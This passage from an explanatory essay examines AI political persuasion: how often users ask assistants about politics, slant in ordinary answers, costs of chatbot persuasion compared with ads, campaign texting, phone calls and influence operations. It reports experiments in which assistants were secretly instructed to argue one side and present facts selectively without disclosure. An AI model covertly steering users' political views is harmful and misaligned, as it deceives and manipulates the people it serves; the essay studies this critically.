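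Other features of the study, however, may have made the effect smaller than it could be elsewhere. The instruction was deliberately mild, and a company could have its assistant argue at greater length or more often. The researchers changed only the system prompt, while a developer could also train a model to persuade. Participants had used the assistant for only about four weeks. Before agreeing to take part, they had also read that they might encounter persuasive information, which could have put them on their guard. Because they found such a small effect, the researchers dropped a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later, so they can't say how long the effect lasted.

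A company could also make its assistant lean left or right on everything instead of pushing one policy. That would give it far more chances to persuade users than basic income did, but would also give outside auditors more answers to compare.

The 3,160 people who signed up weren't typical voters either. They were more likely to have voted in 2024 (83%, compared with 72% of everyone on the voter rolls), and Democrats outnumbered Republicans among them by three to one. None of this suggests that the tenfold difference between stealth and overt persuasion arose by chance, since the researchers measured both in the same group of people. But it makes 0.034 a poor guide to what another company could achieve with another subject.

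### How often people bring up politics

When someone asks an assistant about politics, it has an open opportunity to persuade them. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 American conversations with Claude from late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only 0.51% were about elections or voting. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every 20 weeks. Requests for a recommendation on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, or 25 conversations. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reports that 0.01% is the upper end of Anthropic's 95% interval.

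Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reaches a similar figure from separate data for April and May. Politics and public records accounted for about half a percent of American conversations, the same share as home furnishing. Of the conversations about politics and public records, 3% ended in advice or a recommendation, which is about 0.015% of all American conversations.

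These shares rise near an election. In the eight states with May primaries that had enough data, the political share rose by about 20% relative to states that voted later. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about one American conversation in ten touched on politics, and more than one in twenty was about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* put election-related use at just over 1% in the weeks before that year's vote.

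Timing matters because persuasion fades. An assistant slanted only on Election Day would reach people when they ask the most questions and have the least time to forget its answers before voting.

Data from other chatbots are older. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify 4.30 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025 and counted 3.9% as political. The definition is broad, including help with government forms, and the models tended to label too much as political. Among conversations that users chose to share by a public link, 18.7% were classified as political.

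| Conversations | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public collections, 2023–2025 (Zu) | Politics, policy and dealings with government | 3.9% |
| Claude, US, April–May 2026 (Free Systems) | Politics and public records | 0.5% |
| Velez and colleagues' assistant, August–September 2026 | The midterm elections | 0.7% |
| Claude, US, late September 2026 (Anthropic) | Politics, policy and social issues | 5.75% |
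| The same | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| The same | Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Claude, US, Election Day 2026 (Anthropic) | Politics, broadly | About 10% |
| The same | Elections or voting | More than 5% |

In the largest of Zu's collections, politics appeared in 2.6% of conversations with a single user message and 12.4% of those with eleven or more. Some of that rise comes from the counting method, since one political message was enough to count a conversation and long conversations have more messages. Zu also found that about 65% of users' political messages asked for information or an explanation, while only 9.4% expressed an opinion or argued for one. So in everyday use, a model's skill in debate probably matters less than whether its explanations are slanted.

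### Slant in ordinary answers

An answer can change opinions even if nobody intended it to. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 people read about two events, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led universities to create departments of ethnic studies. Some read summaries by GPT-4o and others read summaries from Wikipedia. The model's ordinary summaries were accurate and nobody had told it to persuade, but they still influenced readers' opinions. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell calls the effects "modest" but thinks they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. Wikipedia's editors also choose what to include, so a difference between the two groups of readers doesn't by itself show which text was slanted.

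AI-written text may also persuade people who never open a chatbot. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results on four debated topics, some with an AI-written summary at the top that stressed either benefits or harms. People who saw a summary had attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to the view it favoured than people who saw none. The researchers chose the slant themselves, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often real summaries are slanted.

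Models can also reduce slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that summaries of news articles were mostly less biased than the articles themselves. When a summary added bias, it tended to lean the same way as the outlet. Of the neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% got a right-leaning summary and 1% a left-leaning one. Of those from left-leaning outlets, 6% got a left-leaning summary and almost none a right-leaning one.

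A model's slant also depends on who is asking. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that models' answers on contentious issues shifted toward the position a user's wording implied, and toward any ideology the user stated. Two neighbours who asked about the same ballot measure in their own words could each get an answer that leaned their way. This would make both a little surer of what they already thought, the opposite of what the stealth assistant tried to do. It wouldn't move the whole electorate in one direction, as a company with a favourite policy might want.

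### When the user asks for the argument

Suppose the mother in the parents' group asks a chatbot for the strongest case against compulsory vaccination, because she expects to hear it from her sister at dinner. She wants a long, entirely one-sided answer, and there is nothing stealthy about giving her one, because she knows the other side is missing and can ask for it next. If she instead asks whether compulsory vaccination is a good idea and gets the same answer, she may think it covers both sides.

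That second situation removes most of the obstacles that limited the stealth assistant. The user has chosen the subject, so the model doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up. It can write 300 words instead of 54 without seeming odd, and a slant is harder to notice in an answer to the user's own question.

Velez and colleagues ran a test that comes close to this. In July, before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with assistants that had been randomly given one of two instructions about social media and mental health. One instruction was to give a balanced account. The other was to make the case for the benefits, never volunteer a harm, acknowledge any harm the user mentioned only briefly before returning to the benefits, and word web searches to find favourable research. Assistants given the second instruction presented facts selectively without disclosing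 that they were arguing for one side.

People who got the slanted version ended up 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media than those who got the balanced one. That is about five times the stealth effect on basic income and about half the overt effect, though on a different subject. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions it was 0.03, which could be due to chance. The slant mostly changed beliefs about harm, including whether scientists agree that social media is harmful. It had no detectable effect on support for banning children under 16 from social media.

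The participants in that test were still paid to discuss a particular subject. People who raise a subject themselves may be easier or harder to persuade. Velez and colleagues expect them to be harder, since people who bring up politics are likely to be the most engaged and have the firmest opinions. A reader of Free Systems' analysis argues that they may be easier, because people ask about things they are unsure of and may give the answer more weight than information they never wanted. Both could be right about the same person, who might be firmly decided on the presidency but not know whom to choose for county council.

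The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral primary but was torn between the incumbent, Karen Bass, and Nithya Raman, a city council member. She asked Claude how to vote strategically, and Claude advised her to vote for Bass. An assistant that secretly favoured Bass could have presented its preference as tactical advice.

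Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in judicial races and on ballot measures than in better-known contests. Voters often know little about judicial candidates and see little news about them, so they would have less information to weigh against a slanted answer. The basic income result, on a subject the assistant had to bring up itself, is therefore only weak reassurance about these contests.

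## Persuading many people: the price of getting a hearing

Someone who asks an assistant how to vote is already paying attention to the answer. A campaign usually has to buy that attention. For a chatbot, the total cost works out as

cost per person persuaded = (cost of exposure + inference cost) / share persuaded

The cost of exposure is what the campaign spends to get one person into a conversation. The share persuaded is the rise in support compared with a control group, so anyone the chatbot puts off cancels out someone it wins over. If exposure costs $2, inference costs 5 cents and support rises by 5 percentage points, each extra supporter takes 20 conversations and costs the campaign $41.

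Reaching people is sometimes free. The stranger in the parents' group spent nothing to reach the other parents, because those parents had joined for their own reasons. But most campaigns want to reach people who never signed up to hear from them.

### Chatbots compared with advertisements

Chen and colleagues estimated these costs in the same study as the tuition experiment, published in 2026 in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. Their two experiments had 10,417 participants. In the second, people either talked to Claude 3.7 Sonnet or watched a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement. The subject was immigration, the minimum wage or which restrooms transgender people may use. The chatbot and the advertisements raised support by almost exactly the same amount, with the advertisements ahead by 0.06 points on a five-point scale.

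To estimate the cost of advertising, the researchers looked at YouTube ads that viewers can't skip. Campaign professionals told them that a thousand views had cost about $50 during the 2024 election, or 5 cents each. Google's figures were much lower, at $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand. People watching YouTube are also less attentive than people in an experiment, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, which reduces the lasting effect from about 5 percentage points to 0.05. At 5 cents a view, that works out to $100 per person persuaded.

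The researchers spent $199.74 on ads inviting people to talk to a chatbot, which they ran through Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and got 55 conversations. Another set of ads offered people $1 for taking part. They also priced recruitment through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per person persuaded |
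|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, ads on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, ads on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, recruitment through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives the range in the published version as $48 to $75.

The comparison favors the chatbot. Chen and colleagues cut the advertisement's effect by 99% but did not cut the chatbot's, although they found that people who came from Meta engaged with it less willingly than people from Prolific. Under their other assumptions, an advertisement costs $1 divided by the fraction of its effect that survives, which is $100 if 1% survives, $48 if about 2% does, and only $7 at the experts' median of 14%. The researchers point out that experts tend to overestimate persuasion, but the chatbot is cheaper only if the median expert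 overestimated by a factor of at least seven. The chatbot's $53 figure also counts people who wrote a single message and left. Counting only the 73 people who wrote at least twice raises it to about $73.

Advertisements are also easier to scale up, because a campaign can buy millions of views but can't make people want to talk. YouTube estimates that a month of ads would reach 42 million people. That would persuade about 21,000 of them even if only 1% of the effect survives. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign would run out of them after persuading 5,500. Meta has far more users, but fewer than 1% of the 8,253 who saw the ad offering $1 wrote two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the ad to 130 million adults would persuade 57,000 of them. They consider this a likely upper limit, partly because the ads came from a university, and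 people respond more readily to universities than to other sponsors.

### How little the computing matters

Inference cost Chen and colleagues about 5 cents per conversation. That is 38 cents per person persuaded if we count the 13-point rise in support right after a conversation, or $1 if we count only the 5 points that lasted. If computing were free, the $74 would fall to $73.

Newer models make little difference. A conversation with GPT-6 Luna costs a fifth of a cent, which adds 4 cents per person persuaded, and one with GPT-6.2 Astra costs 17 cents, which adds $3.40. Computing would become a large part of the bill only with very heavy use of hidden reasoning, which at $1.85 a conversation would add $37. The chatbot would have to be much more persuasive to justify that. By comparison, halving the price of the Meta ads would save about $36.

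The chatbot's effect is the most outdated number in the estimate, because it comes from a Claude model released in 2024. In the later study by Chen and colleagues, models from 2025 immediately raised support for the same tuition policy by 20 points, compared with 13 for the older model. On the minimum wage, chatbots moved opinion by about 14 points, compared with an estimated 6 for an advertisement. If the same fraction of the effect lasts, persuading a person with the 2025 models would cost about a third less, between $31 and $47. That is still more than the $7 it would cost with advertisements, going by the median expert's view. The advertising prices date from the 2024 election, and the response to the Meta ads may also be out of date, since an invitation to chat with an AI was more of a novelty in early 2025.

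Chen and colleagues also describe their result as a cost per vote, but they measured support for policies, and changing someone's vote can be much harder. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, Harris voters who talked to a chatbot supporting Trump moved almost four points toward him on a scale of 0 to 100. According to Science News, that shift seldom changed how anyone planned to vote. In *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, Waldron (2026) reports larger effects elsewhere, with chatbots in many cases moving opposition voters' preferences by 10 percentage points or more. A presidential campaign should therefore expect to pay much more than $48 per vote, though a campaign for a less familiar candidate might not.

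### Text messages in the 2026 midterms

In the 2026 midterms, some American campaigns used text messages to bring voters to a chatbot. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that a person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. Convos, one of the companies selling the service, advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Its chatbots answer within 30 seconds in any language. They draw on the candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points, according to Deseret News (2026), and voters can text the number again any time during the campaign.

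Few people reply. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 of them (about 0.9%) answered, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a CBS News report of a campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied.

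Another vendor, Vector Political, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond. It also said it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, a rate of about 1%. These statements can both be true if the company counts only long exchanges as conversations, since it says that 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. All these figures come from campaigns, their supporters or companies selling the service, and none of them measures whether anyone changed their mind.

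If sending a text costs three cents, the group would spend roughly $3.30 on texts for each conversation at Wisconsin's response rate, plus 17 cents on a frontier model. If the conversations raise support by 5 points, each person persuaded would cost roughly $69, or $39 at the 1.7% response rate. Texting therefore probably costs about as much as Chen and colleagues' other ways of finding people to talk to.

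At that rate, the Wisconsin texts might have gained Taylor about 500 supporters, or 2,000 if the chatbot had the same 20-point immediate effect as the 2025 models and people voted before it faded. Some of the 10,000 people who replied may have only wanted to complain, which would make both numbers too high. Taylor won easily, so neither gain would have changed the result.

Campaigns have reasons to text people even if the texts persuade nobody. The chatbots record what voters care about, and the campaign can use that in its other messages. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, calls himself "personally pretty against AI" in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. His campaign used the chatbots anyway, hoping they would help voters feel heard.

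The formula leaves out ways that outreach can hurt a campaign. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that she gets up to five political texts a day, that they annoy her, and that she can't tell who is behind them. An executive at a company that raises money for progressives worried that people could lead a chatbot into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most experiments measure changes in attitude among people who had to take part, not whether those people thought the outreach was legitimate. A campaign that texts a million people and talks to 10,000 of them also risks irritating the other 990,000. If one in a thousand of those turned against the candidate as a result, the campaign would lose 990 supporters, about twice as many as it gained at the 5-point rate.

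### Telephone calls

A telephone call might get around some of these problems, because people don't have to type. In *The Sound of Persuasion* (*PNAS*, 2026), a study led by Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University, about 4,300 American adults talked by phone with an AI agent that tried to change their view of government spending on either defence or aid to the poor. The agents all had the same instructions and were randomly assigned a male or female voice. Dolan's *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (2026) reports that the voice made no meaningful difference. People changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor, and women tended to be more open to changing their minds than men.

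A deployer can pick any voice at no extra cost, but this result suggests that it gains nothing by choosing a man's voice over a woman's, or the reverse. The subject of the call and the person answering mattered more, and a campaign can control those only by choosing whom to call and what to call about.

The study also provides little evidence about exposure, because the participants had joined through a survey company and knew a call was coming. American campaigns can't freely call everyone else. After robocalls imitating President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats to skip their primary in 2024, the Federal Communications Commission restricted calls that use AI voices. Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026) explains that campaigns can't make such calls to a mobile phone unless its owner has agreed to them. In August 2026 the conservative group Club for Growth asked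 for an exemption, but a spokesperson for the commission said it had "zero plans" to act on the request.

Computing for a 14-minute spoken conversation costs about 87 cents, or $17 per person persuaded if the lasting effect is 5 percentage points. A political campaign would therefore have more trouble finding people willing to take the call than paying for the computing.

### Covert influence operations

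Governments that run covert propaganda don't ask for consent, and they can pay for very large numbers of posts, which Musser estimates cost about a cent each without human review. But they also have trouble finding an audience. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on operations that had used ChatGPT. It documented five, and none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads, which means none gained traction with real audiences. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

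If nobody reads an operation's posts, they persuade nobody, so the cost per person persuaded in the formula is infinite. Making the posts ten times cheaper doesn't help unless people read them.

This evidence has two gaps. OpenAI began publishing these reports in 2024, so the first report covers much weaker models than today's. The reports also cover only the operations OpenAI catches. An operation that attracts real followers may look more like an ordinary account, and one that runs an open model on its own computers never appears in OpenAI's records.

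Tadepalli mentions a more recent case in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, but nobody seems to have measured their effect.

### Is AI persuasion missing?

Tadepalli uses these cases to argue that AI has not been as persuasive in the real world as it was in experiments. If every campaign and intelligence agency can buy something more persuasive than the best human experts, its effects should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms and, according to Tadepalli, admitted that the ads hadn't worked very well. Republicans spent about 90% of that money and lost badly. The polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If AI messages had won voters over late in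 the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted.

Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments are "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their opinions very strongly, and trust the AI by default. A canvasser has to get people to listen before they shut the door.

The evidence about ads is weaker than it looks. Tadepalli contrasts AI-generated ads with experiments that tested conversations. AI makes an ad cheaper to produce, but the ad still can't respond to a viewer's objections. Republicans may also have lost for reasons that no advertising could have changed.

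The polling argument would work only if AI persuasion were large enough to show up in a poll. Vector Political's 30,000 conversations, at 5 points each, would have gained its clients about 1,500 supporters. Even if the whole industry had done 20 times as much, that would be 30,000 people in an electorate of more than 100 million, or 0.03%. No poll could detect that, and a miss of four points in the other direction would hide it. The election results are what the formula predicts if each conversation is as persuasive as in the experiments but hardly anyone has one. Tadepalli is therefore right that AI persuasion had no visible effect on the midterms, but this doesn't show that the experiments overestimate its effect on people who are listening.

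Linch agrees that current models probably don't out-persuade professionals in the real world, but is less sure of the evidence. Linch finds it "surprisingly difficult to know" how persuasive AI is, and thinks researchers understand this much less well than AI's ability in mathematics or cybersecurity. It is even harder to know because campaigns are secretive. Vector Political told NPR that its clients avoid publicity, partly to keep their methods from rivals and partly because they don't know how voters would react. A campaign that had learned to persuade voters with chatbots would have good reason to say nothing until after the next election.

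Linch also defines persuasion more broadly than most experiments do, to include attracting attention and building relationships. A campaign would need those abilities to lower its cost of exposure. An AI whose opening text got replies from 10% of people would help a campaign far more than one that argued slightly better with the 1% who reply now. The experiments can't measure how well an AI gets people to reply, because their participants have already agreed to talk.

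Campaigns have also only recently begun using such chatbots. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had reached roughly half of its target of 100 by July 2026. CBS News describes the campaigns using these chatbots as experimenting. Some uses of AI don't involve talking to voters. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republicans have used a service called Aaru to simulate groups of voters and predict how they would respond to ads. If the predictions are accurate, they could help campaigns persuade a larger share of the millions of people who see their ads, and outsiders looking for AI persuasion wouldn't notice.

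Small effects can still decide close races. The 500 supporters that Wisconsin's texts might have gained would cost about $35,000. That is a small sum for a statewide campaign and would be a bargain in a race decided by 400 votes, though few campaigns know in advance that theirs will be so close. According to Science News, a chatbot may sway undecided voters more easily than people with a settled preference. Contests for judges and local offices have many undecided voters, and a few hundred votes are a larger share of the total there.

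### Who gains when advocacy is cheap

AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* argues that cheap chatbots will help campaigns with little money, because they can replace the personal contact that used to require large budgets and staff. It notes that campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 election cycle, which few newcomers could match.

A residents' group with $200 can pay for more than 1,100 conversations with a frontier model. But if it has to find people through Meta ads, each conversation costs about $3.80, so the group can afford 52 and, by the formula, will persuade two or three people. An opponent with $200,000 can afford 1,000 times as many conversations. Cheap computing has helped both sides equally, so the ratio between them has not changed.

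The group does much better if it already has an audience. Suppose 100 of its newsletter readers talk to its chatbot, at 17 cents each. That costs $17, so if the chatbot persuades five of them, the group has paid $3.40 per person persuaded. Its rich opponent, advertising to strangers, pays more than 20 times as much. Cheap advocacy should therefore favour organisations whose messages people already read, such as unions, churches, clubs and parents' groups. Some of these are small and poor, but large, well-funded ones would benefit too, such as a sitting senator's campaign with a list of a million supporters' phone numbers.

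The companies that run the assistants have the largest audiences. They pay nothing extra to reach them, and they can decide which side their models argue for. In the eight-week experiment, stealth persuasion would have moved a vote on basic income by only about one percentage point, and the true effect may have been zero. But one percentage point of 100 million users is a million people, about 100 times as many as answered the texts in Wisconsin.

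When both sides use chatbots, much of the effect should cancel out. If each side spends $35,000 and persuades 500 people, the margin stays the same and both have less money. Neither can safely stop while the other continues. But the effects may not cancel exactly. In Chen and colleagues' later study, the models raised support by 17 to 26 points when they argued for the liberal position on tuition or wages, and lowered it by only 8 to 12 when they argued against it. The researchers can't tell why, because the two groups were different people who started with opposite opinions. A side with a more persuadable audience or an easier case could come out ahead even if both use the same model.

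Competition would also make attention more expensive. Suppose voters in a district will answer only a fixed number of political texts. If both campaigns send a million, each gets half the replies it would have had alone. At three cents a text and Wisconsin's response rate, the cost of persuading someone would rise from $69 to about $135. People who already get five texts a day may stop reading them, which would hurt little-known local candidates more than well-known senators.

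Voters might benefit from hearing both sides argue in full, but few would hear both. If 1% of people reply to each campaign's chatbot, and replying to one doesn't make them more or less likely to reply to the other, only one voter in 10,000 talks to both. People who enjoy politics are probably more likely to answer both, so the real number would be higher, but their minds are also the hardest to change.
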